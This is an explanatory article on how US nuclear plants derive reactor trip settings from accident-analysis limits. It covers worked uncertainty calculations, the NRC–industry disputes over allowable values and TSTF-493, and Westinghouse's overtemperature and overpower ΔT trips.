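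If the analysts raise the analytical limit by 50 psi, to 2,460 psig, the safety valves open only half a second after the pressure reaches it, and the peak pressure rises by 25 psi. If they instead lengthen the delay from two seconds to four, the peak rises by 50 psi. In this example, a slow channel raises the peak more than a fairly large error in the assumed trip value. An analytical limit is therefore incomplete without its delay, and a plant that kept the same limit but installed slower sensors would need a new analysis.

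In a real plant the rates change from moment to moment, so engineers use computer codes that track the power, the heat in the fuel, the coolant flow and the steam in the pressuriser together.

The same fault also threatens the fuel, but the worst-case assumptions for the fuel are different. Higher pressure helps prevent a boiling crisis, so analysts looking for the lowest departure from nucleate boiling ratio assume that the spray and relief valves work and hold the pressure down. The pressure may then never reach 2,410 psig, and the reactor may trip on another signal, such as one that compares coolant temperatures. Engineers therefore need at least two analyses of the same event, one for each safety limit.

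### What the limit certifies

An analytical limit is the value of a monitored variable by which the accident analysis assumes the trip signal will come. If the signal comes by then, the plant started within the assumed conditions, and the rods move within the assumed delay, the analysed accidents that depend on this trip have acceptable outcomes.

The acceptable outcome depends on the accident. Criterion 20 of the General Design Criteria requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its design limits during disturbances expected within a plant's lifetime, and to detect accidents and start the systems that deal with them. In some rare accidents, such as the break of a large pipe, the NRC accepts some damage to the cladding as long as the core stays coolable and releases stay within regulatory limits. An accident can therefore damage fuel even if the trip occurs at its analytical limit,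 as the analysts assumed.

The claim also covers only the accidents on the list. *Accident Analyses*, a chapter of a safety analysis report for a Westinghouse plant, covers the "representative initiating events" in Regulatory Guide 1.70, the NRC's template for such reports. Each of these events stands for a family of similar ones, as a turbine trip can stand for a loss of load. The chapter also notes entries that do not apply to the plant's design. One is a faulty pressure regulator, the source of Hope Creek's problem, because the Westinghouse steam supply system has no such regulator.

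This method works if the analysts picked the worst accident in each family and left out no important family. They can't confirm either condition from the analytical limit itself. In 1979, the reactor at Three Mile Island tripped on high pressure within seconds, but much of its core melted hours later because a relief valve had stuck open and the operators had cut back the emergency cooling.

Changes to a plant can add accidents to the list that engineers must analyse. Some operators want to remove the automatic reactor trip on a turbine trip at low power, so that a brief turbine problem need not shut down the reactor. At half power, the loss of load is milder and the pressure stays within its limit. But the generator supplies the coolant pumps for only about 30 seconds after the turbine trips, and then the plant must switch them to outside power. If the switch fails, the pumps stop while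 the reactor is still at half power. With the old trip, the rods would already have been in the core for half a minute. The engineers therefore have to analyse a loss of coolant flow that previously did not matter, and its outcome depends on a different trip.

The claim also fails if the plant does not match the analysts' assumptions, for instance because an instrument responds more slowly than specified. The NRC staff wrote in the 2021 guide that the analyses have to bound both the real plant and the real behaviour of its equipment, or their conclusions might not hold.

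### Whether analytical limits are surrogate safety limits

In DG-1141, the NRC staff called analytical limits "surrogate safety limits" and considered them "subject to the same requirements and guidance as safety limits". They reasoned that safety analyses show a plant will stay within its safety limits if certain actions start before the analytical limits are exceeded, so a plant protects its safety limits by protecting its analytical limits.

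The draft also covered periodic tests, in which technicians measure the value at which a channel trips. If that value was outside its permitted band, the staff wanted the licensee to conclude that the channel was not working as required and to take corrective action, which might include shutting down the reactor immediately.

The NRC received more than 600 comments from 11 groups and individuals. Hutchins objected on behalf of the industry that equating the two kinds of limit could cause confusion about the rules for exceeding a safety limit, under which only the NRC can allow a restart. NuScale, a designer of small reactors, said the same problem could arise whenever a periodic test found a setting outside its tolerance, and proposed deleting the sentence about surrogates. DTE complained that the draft did not define the term and asked what it meant for settings that had no analytical limit.

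NuScale's second argument was that vendors usually keep some margin between analytical limits and safety limits. Vendors base core limits largely on the worst moment in the life of a fuel load, so limits that depend on how much of the fuel has been used can have substantial margin for most of that time.

The objection about tests is sound but limited. A test shows where a channel would have tripped, but gives little information about what the plant did. Technicians might find that a pressure channel's trip point had drifted to 2,430 psig, though the plant's pressure had stayed near 2,235 psig all year. The channel needs attention, and the plant was less well protected than its analysis indicated, but no barrier was under unusual load. A shutdown that only the NRC can end would be a disproportionate response.

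It is less clear that the staff ever intended this. In the formal guidance in DG-1141, they wrote that settings protecting surrogate limits must meet the same criteria as settings protecting safety limits directly. This requirement concerns how carefully engineers calculate settings and adds no rule about shutting down. The background section was broader, and a licensee could reasonably have read its phrase "the same requirements" as including the shutdown rule.

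The loss-of-load example suggests a stronger objection than the one about tests. In that example, the pressure exceeds the analytical limit by 125 psi even though the plant responds as designed. When a channel trips close to its analytical limit, the variable will overshoot the limit, which is set to allow for this. If exceeding an analytical limit counted as a violation, as exceeding a safety limit does, a plant could need permission to restart after a successful trip.

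The staff's reply, drafted around 2015, appears in the NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*. Its main example was fuel temperature in a pressurised-water reactor. Instruments do not measure this temperature, so the protection system can guard it only through analytical limits on measured variables. In practice, those limits replace the safety limit, so the staff wanted engineers to calculate the associated settings with great mathematical and statistical rigour.

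They also conceded that a plant could exceed an analytical limit without exceeding the safety limit, because the analyses contain margin. But nobody had quantified that margin, and the plant's behaviour beyond the analysed range was "not necessarily linear", so relying on the margin seemed unreasonable to them.

While the pressuriser contains steam, expanding coolant can compress it, and the pressure rises at a moderate rate. If the coolant expands so much that the tank fills with water, there is no steam left to compress, and a small further expansion raises the pressure sharply. An engineer who extended the earlier trend in a straight line would badly underestimate the peak. The 130 psi left over in the example therefore applies only to a trip that comes within the assumptions, and can't be used to work out how much later the trip could safely be.

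This is a good argument for calculating settings strictly, and it does not depend on the word "surrogate". The staff seem to have reached a similar view. They acknowledged that their reasoning applied more to writing technical specifications than to computing the numbers in them, which was the guide's purpose, and removed the references to surrogate safety limits. They also deleted the sentence about technical specifications and shutting down the reactor. They said they disagreed with some other claims in the comments but did not discuss them.

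The substance remained in a 2015 draft of the final guide, which the agency also released in the *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*. The draft warns that a setting calculated in some other way could let a plant operate in "an unanalyzed condition", in which it would be unknown how well the safety limit was protected and whether the margin in the analyses had been used up.

The NRC never issued either text. It stopped work on DG-1141 because ISA was about to revise its standard substantially, and when it released the documents it attached a notice that they reflected their author's opinions and had no regulatory significance. After ISA published the 2018 edition, the NRC wrote a new draft, DG-1363, and based its final guide of February 2021 on that draft. The final guide refers to settings that protect "safety and analytical limits", which treats the two as separate, and does not use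 the word "surrogate".

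## The trip setting and the number in the licence

Accident analysts work with analytical limits, but the licence governs the instruments through limiting safety system settings. The regulation defines these as "settings for automatic protective devices related to those variables having significant safety functions". If a variable has a safety limit, the setting must trigger protective action before the plant exceeds that limit. A licensee who finds that an automatic safety system does not work as required must notify the NRC, review the matter and take appropriate action, which may include shutting the reactor down.

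The regulation does not define "settings", as the NRC staff noted in DG-1141. They took it to mean the value at which an instrument should act under test or calibration conditions. In an accident, the channel will trip at a somewhat different value because of errors that nobody can see at the time, and instrument drift also moves the value between tests. "The setting" could therefore be the value technicians aim for when they adjust the channel, the worst value they may leave it at, or the worst value they may find it at when they next test it.

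In 1999 the industry and the regulator still disagreed about which number to put in the licence. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Final Revision 3 to Regulatory Guide 1.105* (1999), a letter from the NRC's expert advisers, the industry standard let a plant use its trip setpoint, its allowable value or both. The NRC staff had chosen the allowable value for the standard technical specifications. Westinghouse argued for the trip setpoint because technicians control the setting they leave a channel at, but not the setting they find later. Everyone agreed that safety was not at stake, and the committee recommended issuing a guide that allowed either option.

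### The numbers around a trip setting

The Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF) later tried to settle the vocabulary in a proposal called TSTF-493. The definitions below follow an early revision of it. The terms are easiest to tell apart by when technicians need them during a periodic test.

| Term | What it is | When technicians use it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowable value | The least conservative value at which the channel would still have protected the analytical limit | At the start of the test, to judge whether the channel could have done its job |
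| As-found tolerance | A band on both sides of the expected setting that covers the normal movement between tests | At the start of the test, to judge whether the channel is behaving as engineers predicted |
| Nominal trip setpoint | The setting the licensee has chosen, equal to the limiting trip setpoint or more conservative | At the end of the test, as the value to aim for |
| As-left tolerance | A narrow band around the chosen setting, needed because nobody can adjust an instrument exactly | At the end of the test, to judge the adjustment |
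| Limiting trip setpoint | The least conservative setting that still allows for total loop uncertainty before the analytical limit | At the end of the test, as the outer bound on the chosen setting |

The allowable value lies closer to the analytical limit than the limiting trip setpoint does. The limiting trip setpoint applies when technicians adjust a channel, so it has to leave room for months of drift before the next test. The allowable value applies at that test, when the drift has already happened and technicians can measure it.

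### From the analytical limit to the setting

For a variable that is dangerous when high, the 2018 industry standard calculates the limiting trip setpoint as follows, according to a commenter in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021):

limiting trip setpoint = analytical limit − total loop uncertainty

For a variable that is dangerous when low, engineers add the uncertainty instead.

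To find the total, engineers first estimate each source of error separately. The standard requires a 95/95 allowance for each random error. If there are too few data for that, engineers must use a bounding estimate, document the reasons for it and treat it as a 95/95 value. They then square the allowances for the independent random errors, add the squares and take the square root, because unrelated errors are rarely all large and in the same direction. Errors that depend on each other, or that always push the reading in the same direction, do not cancel in this way, so engineers usually add them in full.

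In the loss-of-load example, the high-pressure trip had an analytical limit of 2,410 psig. Suppose that its instrument measures from 1,700 to 2,500 psig, a span of 800 psi, and has the following errors, which are invented but realistic.

| Source of error | Allowance | Does a periodic test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the channel, including how closely technicians can set it | 4 psi | Yes |
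| Error of the test equipment | 2 psi | Yes |
| Drift between calibrations | 4 psi | Yes |
| Heat around the sensor during the disturbance | 8 psi | No |
| Constant tendency to read low | 5 psi | No |

The first four are random and independent, so:

total loop uncertainty = √(4² + 2² + 4² + 8²) + 5 = 10 + 5 = 15 psi

The limiting trip setpoint is therefore 2,410 − 15 = 2,395 psig. Adding all five errors would give 23 psi and a setpoint of 2,387 psig. The as-found tolerance covers only the errors that a test can detect, so it is ±√(4² + 2² + 4²) = ±6 psi. The allowable value must leave room for the errors that a test cannot detect, so it is 2,410 − 8 − 5 = 2,397 psig.

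Drift is harder to estimate than the table suggests. The NRC's 2021 guide gives the example of a transmitter that is calibrated every 24 months and whose maker specifies a drift of 0.25 percent of span per six months. On the 800 psi span, that is 2 psi in each of four periods. If the drift always goes the same way, it reaches 8 psi. If each period's drift is independent, the combined allowance is √(4 × 2²) = 4 psi, the figure in the table. Engineers and the NRC have long debated which calculation to use.

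When engineers calculate total loop uncertainty, a large drift estimate is cautious because it moves the setpoint further from the analytical limit. A small estimate is cautious for the as-found tolerance, since a wide band could hide a failing instrument. The 2018 standard makes this point in a footnote. With 8 psi of drift, the limiting trip setpoint in the example would fall by about 2 psi, and the as-found tolerance would grow from 6 psi to about 9.

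### One-sided and two-sided limits

A 95 percent allowance can also mean either that it covers the middle 95 percent of errors or that it gives a 95 percent chance of a trip before the analytical limit. DG-1141 used the first meaning, which leaves 2.5 percent of errors beyond each end. Only errors that make the channel trip late endanger the plant, so this gives a 97.5 percent chance of a trip before the limit. GE Hitachi, a reactor supplier, objected that its licensed safety analyses assumed 95 percent. It calculated that the stricter rule would add little protection and could cause noticeably more needless trips, because it moved settings closer to normal operation.

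In the pressure example the difference is small. An allowance of 10 psi for random error would shrink to about 8.4 psi if only late trips counted, and normal operation is 150 psi below the setting. The objection matters more for variables that normally run close to their trip settings.

The staff pointed out that the criterion applies to each channel separately and that plants have several channels. If a trip needs two of four channels, it comes late only when at least three of them are late. With independent errors and a 5 percent chance of lateness for each channel, that happens about once in 2,000 demands. With a 2.5 percent chance, it happens about once in 16,000. But identical instruments in the same place may drift together, and redundancy then helps much less. An NRC engineer formally objected to the new guide, and one commenter took the objection to be a request for a stricter criterion.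 The NRC reviewed the objection and changed nothing.

### The whole line for one pressure trip

Westinghouse plants commonly set the high-pressure trip at 2,385 psig. Using this value as the nominal trip setpoint completes the example's number line, which already includes the limits and pressures calculated earlier.

| Pressure (psig) | Level | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,235 | Normal operation | Design of the plant |
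| 2,379 to 2,391 | As-found tolerance | Nominal trip setpoint ± 6 psi |
| 2,385 | Nominal trip setpoint | Choice of the licensee |
| 2,395 | Limiting trip setpoint | Analytical limit less all instrument error |
| 2,397 | Allowable value | Analytical limit less the errors that tests cannot reveal |
| 2,410 | Analytical limit | Assumption in the accident analysis |
| 2,485 | Safety valves open | Design pressure |
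| 2,535 | Calculated peak in the pressuriser | Accident analysis |
| 2,605 | Calculated peak at the pump outlets | Accident analysis |
| 2,735 | Safety limit | 110 percent of design pressure |
| 3,110 | Test of the new, unfuelled system | 125 percent of design pressure |

Of the 500 psi between normal operation and the safety limit, 150 psi lets the plant operate without needless trips, and 25 psi separates the nominal trip setpoint from the analytical limit. Instrument error accounts for 15 of those 25 psi, and the licensee added the other 10 voluntarily. The remaining 325 psi covers the overshoot, the higher pressure at the pumps and the unused margin. Instrument error therefore takes up only 3 percent of the 500 psi, and most of the rest allows for normal operation and for the delay between the trip signal and its effect.

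If the channel has no error and trips at 2,385 psig, the rods start to fall about half a second sooner than in the analysis. The trip comes 25 psi lower, but the peak pressure is only about 12 psi lower because the safety valves slow the rise before the peak.

More accurate measurement can reduce the margin needed for error. Accident analyses traditionally assumed that a reactor was running slightly above its licensed power, to allow for error in measuring that power. A commenter on the NRC's guide listed 26 plants that had installed a more accurate ultrasonic flow meter and received approval to raise their power by about 1.3 to 1.7 percent.

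The NRC can refuse such requests. In 2006 it refused to let the LaSalle plant in Illinois raise the temperature limit on its cooling water from 100 to 101.5°F in return for more precise thermometers, because the licensee had not shown that the thermometers were accurate enough. The limit later rose to 101.25°F. Neither case involves a trip setting, but both show that a licensee has to prove its instruments are accurate before it can use the margin.

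### Settings placed on the limit

According to an early edition of the NRC's setpoint guide, the abnormal event that utilities reported most often from January 1972 to June 1973 was a protective setting that had drifted outside its technical specification. The preface to ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000) attributes this mainly to engineers leaving too little margin between the setting and the limit in the specification, and in some cases making the two equal.

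If a channel is set exactly at its limit and is equally likely to drift up or down, it will be out of compliance at about half its tests even when nothing is wrong with it. Other settings were so close to the end of the instrument's range that drift carried them outside it and left the trip unable to work. Poor instrument design and questionable calibration procedures caused some of the other problems.

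From 1976 to 1978, licensees still filed an average of 258 reports a year of drift beyond the specification limits, 10 percent of all their event reports, according to the NRC's *Set Point Drift in Instrumentation*. The NRC staff judged the danger to be very small and did not try to calculate it, because drift would affect every accident analysis. They noted that plants have several channels and usually several different signals for the same function, and that technicians regularly find and correct drift. They also argued that variables change so fast in serious accidents that a slightly wrong setting hardly delays the trip. If pressure changes at 50 psi per second, 4 psi of drift delays the trip by less than a tenth of a second.

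That argument works for small drift but not for a setting that has moved outside the instrument's range, because the trip then never happens. The staff conceded that identical channels measuring the same variable would not drift independently, and their figures did not show how often several channels had drifted at once. Their conclusion was probably right for ordinary drift, but it rested on judgement.

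In February 1986 the NRC endorsed the industry's first setpoint standard, from 1982, and that May it closed the issue without new requirements. When licensees then calculated their settings formally, many found that the results conflicted with the values in their calibration procedures. Some technicians had also misunderstood how the setting they found during a test related to the allowable value.

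### What a passing test proves

Using an allowable value let a channel drift a little without breaching the licence, which solved the problem of constant violations. But many licences listed only the allowable value, while the setting technicians returned the channel to was in documents the licensee controlled. If technicians found the channel on the safe side of the allowable value, the licence did not require them to reset it.

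Suppose technicians find that the pressure channel trips at 2,396 psig. It passes, because the allowable value is 2,397. If they leave it there, the full 15 psi of uncertainty still applies until the next test, and the channel could trip as late as 2,411 psig, just past the analytical limit. Westinghouse's point about the setting that technicians leave was therefore important, because the value found at a test shows only that the channel would have worked that day, and protection until the next test depends on the setting they leave.

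A very cautious setting could also hide a fault. If a licensee set the channel to trip at 2,350 psig and later found it tripping at 2,390, it would still be on the safe side of the allowable value. But the setting would have moved 40 psi when engineers expected at most 6, so they could not predict where it would be at the next test.

In September 2002, while reviewing one plant's licence amendment, NRC staff also became concerned that some methods in the industry's recommended practice could give unsafe allowable values. This can happen when engineers add the errors that a test reveals to the limiting trip setpoint. In the example, that gives an allowable value of 2,395 + 6 = 2,401 psig. This is only 9 psi below the analytical limit, but the errors that the test cannot reveal could reach 13 psi.

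After almost four years of meetings and letters, the NRC set out its position in Regulatory Issue Summary 2006-17, dated 24 August 2006. The TSTF draft gives the staff's view that the limiting trip setpoint, rather than the allowable value, is the setting the regulation requires to protect a safety limit. Under the summary, technicians who find a channel outside a band with upper and lower limits must also evaluate it at once, before returning it to service, even if it has moved in the safe direction.

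NEI had asked the NRC to postpone the summary, but the NRC (2006) refused in a letter a week before publication. It wrote that licensees understood that such a summary required no specific action, and that the matter raised no safety concern needing immediate action. In a draft paper of October 2008, NEI complained that the guidance had become compulsory in practice. When the owner of the Monticello plant in Minnesota applied to raise its power, the staff said they would not accept the application for review unless the owner promised to follow the summary. NEI's complaint is hard to dismiss, because a plant that needs the NRC's approval for something else can't easily refuse such a request.

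In TSTF-493, the industry's compromise, the task force wrote that it did not share the NRC's concern but proposed two notes for the specifications. Under the notes, technicians must evaluate a channel found outside its as-found tolerance before returning it to service. They must also reset every channel to within its as-left tolerance at the end of a test, or declare it inoperable. In the pressure example, with an as-left tolerance of 4 psi, a test has four possible results.

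| Setting found | What the licensee does |
|---|---|
| 2,381 to 2,389 psig | Records the result |
| Outside that range, but within 2,379 to 2,391 psig | Resets the channel |
| Below 2,379 psig, or above 2,391 and up to 2,397 psig | Evaluates the channel, resets it, and enters the finding in the plant's corrective action programme |
| Above 2,397 psig | Declares the channel inoperable until technicians have reset and evaluated it |

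The staff also worried that some plants used unnecessarily wide as-left tolerances, which could hide a failing instrument. The task force agreed that this was possible but noted that wider tolerances also let technicians adjust a channel less often, which makes its long-term drift easier to see when they compare each setting they find with the one they last left.

According to the NRC's 2021 guide, many older plants set their allowable values without a consistent, formal analysis of instrument error, and the as-found tolerance is now the benchmark for whether a channel works. Many licences still contain an allowable value, but a channel on the safe side of it can now fail the check for normal behaviour.

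### Which trips count

The staff and the industry also disagreed about which trips the regulation covers. A high-pressure trip clearly counts, because coolant pressure has a safety limit. It is less clear whether the regulation covers a signal that closes the containment's valves after a pipe break. That signal is very important for safety, but the standard Westinghouse specifications set no safety limit for the containment.

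In a May 2008 memorandum, the staff concluded that limiting safety system settings could include every automatic function in the specifications that mitigates an expected disturbance or a postulated accident. NEI replied that the duty to protect safety limits applies only to expected disturbances. It also objected that the dispute had moved from a method of calculation to calibration and then to scope, and that the staff had changed their position without involving other parties or analysing the costs. NEI had submitted two technical reports defending its view of calculation and calibration, but the NRC had declined to review them.

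The text of the regulation supports the staff's reading on scope. Its definition refers to variables with significant safety functions and does not mention safety limits. The next sentence adds a requirement for settings on variables that have a safety limit, which would be odd wording if every setting protected a safety limit. The TSTF draft accepted that all operating licences contain settings unrelated to safety limits, and that a licensee must act if those systems do not work. NEI had a better case on procedure, because the staff's reading would have extended the stricter testing to many more channels.

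The task force wanted the two notes to cover only trips that directly protect a safety limit during expected disturbances. It also proposed exceptions for mechanical switches, safety relief valves and purely digital parts. A float switch that has moved, for example, is little evidence of an instrument's accuracy, and digital logic does not drift.

The NRC's eventual guidance separated the two questions. For one boiling-water design, NRC staff listed 14 typical specifications whose settings a plant would have to calculate by an approved method. They include those for emergency cooling, containment isolation and the control room's air supply. Each plant identifies which of these settings meet the regulation's definition, and those receive the stricter tests.

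The classification still matters because the NRC has never said how carefully engineers must calculate the remaining settings. In 1999 its advisers asked for guidance on less rigorous methods for less important settings. In its 2021 guide, the NRC wrote that its staff still had no specific position on the right method for channels whose settings are not limiting safety system settings.

### Moving the values out of the licence

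The NRC's *Notice of Availability of the Models for Plant-Specific Adoption* (2010) describes two ways for licensees to adopt the final version of TSTF-493, which the agency approved for general use in May 2010. Under Option A, the values stay in the technical specifications and the plant adds the new test requirements as footnotes. Under Option B, the plant moves its allowable values and nominal trip setpoints into its safety analysis report, or a manual that forms part of it, and in return adds a setpoint control program to the administrative section of its specifications.

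The program keeps the rules for the settings in the licence but moves the numbers out of it. It lists the functions it covers, identifies the calculation method that the NRC has approved, and requires technicians to check each setting against its tolerances. The licensee may change a setting under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule that lets a plant make certain changes without prior approval, as long as it follows the method. A substantive change to the method or the program needs a licence amendment.

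Suppose the plant in the pressure example replaces its transmitters with a type whose error from heat is 4 psi instead of 8. Total loop uncertainty falls to about 12 psi, and the limiting trip setpoint rises from 2,395 to nearly 2,398 psig. The licensee could recalculate its settings without asking the NRC. But if the approved method assumed that drift accumulates in one direction, the licensee would need NRC approval before treating each six months of drift as independent, even if that changed the setpoint less.

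The NRC requires a licensee to report any change to a setting or tolerance by letter within 60 days, with the old and new values. The licensee must keep the data and calculations available for inspectors, and the program must ensure that settings follow the current accident analysis and the installed equipment. For instance, if an update to the accident analysis lowers the analytical limit, the old setpoint may no longer be acceptable even though the instrument has not changed.

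The arrangement resembles the core operating limits report, which lets a plant update the curves for its core after each refuelling. It suits settings because most of the judgement goes into the method and the error estimates, and the final number follows by arithmetic. However, a mistake in that arithmetic can take effect up to two months before the NRC learns of the change. The NRC tries to limit this risk by requiring the plant's application to explain how it will estimate each error at the 95/95 level, which errors it treats as independent and why, and how an independent reviewer will check the calculations.

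Licensees must document whichever calculation method they use. The NRC requires this through its regulations, which incorporate IEEE 603-1991, a standard for reactor safety systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Some older plants follow earlier standards that also require them to determine and document their setpoints.

In December 2025 the NRC (2025) proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603 as well, and said this would make licensing more efficient without affecting safety. The public comment period closed on 17 February 2026. In September, a rulemaking timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors, listed the final rule as due on 30 October 2026.

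## Trips for quantities that no instrument reads

A sensor can measure pressure, so a pressure trip needs only one fixed setting. No sensor can measure the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR), but the protection system has to trip the reactor before the ratio falls too low. Westinghouse's system uses the measurable variables that determine DNBR as proxies for it, and continuously recalculates the trip setting from them while the plant runs.

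### The overtemperature trip

The difference between the hot-leg and cold-leg temperatures is called delta-T (ΔT). The coolant pumps move a nearly constant volume of water each second, so ΔT is nearly proportional to core power. *Design Bases for the Thermal Overpower ΔT and Thermal Overtemperature ΔT Trip* (Ellenberger, Chen and colleagues, 1986) describes Westinghouse's method and gives figures for a typical plant, where ΔT at full power is 61.6°F.

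Power alone does not determine DNBR, which also depends on the coolant's temperature and pressure. Each channel of the overtemperature ΔT trip therefore calculates how large ΔT may be under present conditions. The reactor trips when the measured ΔT exceeds that value in two channels. With some notation simplified, the equation is:

setpoint = K₁ − K₂ × L(T − T′) + K₃ × (P − P′) − f(ΔI)

The setpoint is a fraction of the full-power ΔT. T is the average of the hot-leg and cold-leg temperatures, P is the pressuriser pressure, and T′ and P′ are their normal values at full power. L is a correction for delay, and f(ΔI) is a penalty for uneven power. NextEra Energy's *Seabrook Reload Cycle 25 Core Operating Limits Report* (2026) gives the constants for the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire.

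K₁ is 1.210, so when temperature and pressure are at their normal values and power is spread evenly enough, the reactor trips at 121 percent of the full-power ΔT.

K₂ is 0.021 per °F, so each degree above the normal average temperature, which is at most 589.1°F, lowers the setpoint by 2.1 percentage points, because hotter water is closer to boiling. K₃ is 0.0011 per psi, so each extra psi raises the setpoint by 0.11 percentage points, because higher pressure raises the boiling point.

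The term f(ΔI) accounts for how power is distributed between the top and bottom of the core, which ΔT does not show. At the same total power, a core with most of its power in one half puts more heat through the hottest stretch of a rod than a core with evenly spread power. Neutron detectors outside the vessel have an upper and a lower section, and ΔI is the upper reading minus the lower, in percent of full power. At Seabrook, f(ΔI) does not lower the setpoint while ΔI is between −20 and +8. Each percent below −20 lowers the setpoint by 2.87 points, and each percent above +8 lowers it by 1.71. The reduction starts sooner for a top-heavy core, probably because water has already absorbed heat by the time it reaches the top.

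### Correcting for slow thermometers

The temperature readings lag behind the core. Hot water has to travel along the pipe, and in some plants through a narrow bypass line, before it reaches the sensor, which then takes time to warm up. The correction L is a lead/lag circuit, which engineers write as:

L = (1 + τ₁s) ÷ (1 + τ₂s)

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are times in seconds (28 and 4 at Seabrook), and s is the standard notation for a rate of change. If the temperature jumps by 1°F, the circuit's output first jumps by 28 ÷ 4 = 7°F and then settles back to 1°F. If the temperature climbs steadily, the output soon matches what the reading will be 28 − 4 = 24 seconds later. When the average temperature is rising by 0.25°F per second, the output is therefore 6°F above the reading, which lowers the setpoint by a further 12.6 points.

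The circuit also amplifies electrical noise. A 0.5°F fluctuation briefly looks like 3.5°F and moves the setpoint by about 7 points, which could cause a needless trip. Ellenberger and colleagues therefore advise caution with long lead times, and Seabrook's channels include filters to smooth the signal.

### A fall of 100 psi

Suppose that Seabrook is running at full power with everything at its normal value, and that pressure falls by 100 psi, from 2,235 to 2,135 psig. The new setpoint is:

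1.210 − 0.0011 × 100 = 1.100

The trip would now come at 110 percent of the full-power ΔT instead of 121 percent. For a plant with a full-power ΔT of 61.6°F, that is 67.8°F instead of 74.5°F. The reactor keeps running because its actual ΔT is still 100 percent, but the margin to the trip has fallen from 21 percentage points to 10. If pressure kept falling at constant power and temperature, the setpoint would reach 100 percent once pressure had fallen 191 psi in total, and the reactor would trip at about 2,044 psig.

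Several small changes can add up to a trip that none of them would cause alone.

| Steady conditions at full power | Overtemperature setpoint (percent of full-power ΔT) |
|---|---|
| All values normal | 121.0 |
| Pressure 100 psi low | 110.0 |
| Average temperature 4°F high | 112.6 |
| ΔI at +12 percent | 114.2 |
| All three together | 94.8, so the reactor trips |

In this equation, a pressure rise of about 19 psi (K₂ divided by K₃) offsets a one-degree rise in temperature. Protection systems in reactors from Combustion Engineering, another American manufacturer, instead calculate the lowest acceptable pressure from the power, inlet temperature and power imbalance, and trip the reactor if the pressure falls below it. In one such plant's formula, each degree of inlet temperature raises that minimum by 17 psi. The similar figures are modest evidence that both formulas follow the same physics.

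### How engineers choose the constants

Engineers redraw the core limit curves described earlier as ΔT against average temperature and mark the four corners of the region that the trip has to protect. They fit several flat surfaces to the corners, keep those that stay on the safe side of every curve, and choose the one that leaves the plant the most room to operate.

The real limits are curved, so a flat surface trips the reactor earlier than necessary in some conditions. Westinghouse accepted this to keep the equipment simple. Its operating plants calculate the setpoints with analog circuits, according to *Bases of Digital Overpower and Overtemperature Delta-T (OPAT/OTAT) Reactor Trips*, a Westinghouse document on the digital versions for its newer AP1000.

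The chosen surface serves the same purpose as an analytical limit, and K₁ must then be lowered to allow for instrument error. At Westinghouse's typical plant, the surface lies at 121.6 percent under normal conditions, and subtracting 9.6 points for errors gives a nominal trip setpoint of 112.0 percent. Westinghouse added the separate errors in full. It later introduced a statistical method of combining them, and the NRC accepted the older sum because it was more cautious. At the same plant, the turbine automatically reduces its load when ΔT comes within 3 points of the trip, which may make the trip unnecessary.

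Because the setpoint moves, NextEra Energy states Seabrook's allowable value as how far the channel's actual setpoint may exceed the value that the equation gives at that moment. For the ΔT, temperature and pressure inputs, the limit is 0.5 percent of the ΔT instrument's span.

### The overpower trip

The companion trip, overpower ΔT, keeps the centre of the fuel pellets from melting. No instrument reads the temperature there either. Ellenberger and colleagues keep the calculated value below 4,700°F (about 2,590°C) to leave a margin below the melting point for calculation errors.

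Westinghouse found that it could control the linear heat rate, which determines that temperature, by limiting the power of the whole core, typically to 118 percent of the rated value. The trip uses the same ΔT signal but a different setpoint:

setpoint = K₄ − K₅ × D(T) − K₆ × (T − T″) − f(ΔI)

T″ is again the normal average temperature at full power. At Seabrook, K₄ is 1.116. D is a circuit that responds only while the temperature is changing, to compensate for delays in the pipes and sensors. K₅ is 0.020 per °F when the temperature is rising and zero when it is falling, so a cooling plant gets no extra allowance.

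K₆ corrects for changes in the water's heat capacity and density as it gets hotter. Near its boiling point, water needs more heat to warm by one degree, and this outweighs the fall in its density. The same power therefore produces a smaller ΔT in hotter coolant, and an uncorrected trip would come too late. K₆ is only 0.00175 per °F, so 10°F of extra temperature lowers the overpower setpoint by less than 2 points, compared with 21 points for the overtemperature setpoint.

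At normal temperature and pressure, the overpower trip acts first, at 111.6 percent. The overtemperature setpoint drops below that level once the average temperature is about 5°F above normal or the pressure about 85 psi below normal. Together the two trips limit power in ordinary conditions and lower the limit quickly when the coolant gets hotter or loses pressure.

Total power is a good proxy for the hottest spot only if the power cannot become too concentrated. To check this, Westinghouse simulated many faults, such as control rods moving when they should not, and plotted the highest local power in each against the power imbalance between the top and bottom of the core. In plants with its newer fuel designs, every result stayed well below the fuel melting threshold of about 23 kilowatts per foot (75 kilowatts per metre) while total power stayed within 118 percent of rated power. Those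 plants therefore need no imbalance penalty in the overpower trip, and Seabrook has disabled it.

### Where the proxies hold

The overtemperature trip relies on inferring the DNBR of the hottest rod from a few temperatures, a pressure and a neutron reading. Each step of the inference holds only under certain conditions, so other equipment and rules have to keep the plant within them.

| Condition | Why the trip depends on it | What keeps the plant within it |
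|---|---|---|
| Power up to about 118 percent | Engineers calculated the core limits only up to this power | Overpower ΔT trip and high neutron flux trip |
| Pressure in a set range, typically 1,800 to 2,400 psi absolute | Engineers calculated the core limits only for this range | High-pressure and low-pressure trips |
| No boiling in the hot leg | ΔT no longer shows power once the water boils | The overtemperature trip's own setpoint, and the steam generator safety valves |
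| Little steam at the core outlet, at most 15 percent by weight | The formula for critical heat flux has test data only up to about this point | A limit that engineers build into the core limits |
| Steady, high coolant flow | ΔT is proportional to power only at constant flow | Trips on low flow and on slowing pumps |
| No unexpected concentration of power | ΔI shows only the difference between top and bottom | Operating limits on ΔI and on how far control rods may be inserted |

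As long as the steam generators contain water and their safety valves open, there is one physical limit on the coolant temperatures that the overtemperature trip has to cover. The open valves keep the steam's pressure, and therefore its temperature, from rising much further. The coolant can then be hotter than the steam only by the difference needed to transfer the core's heat, which engineers can calculate.

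Some of the boundaries are limiting conditions for operation (LCOs). Seabrook must keep its pressure at or above 2,185 psig and its average temperature at or below 595.1°F, because the accident analyses start from those values. NRC staff therefore write in the standard bases that the trip setpoints prevent a low DNBR "in combination with all the LCOs".

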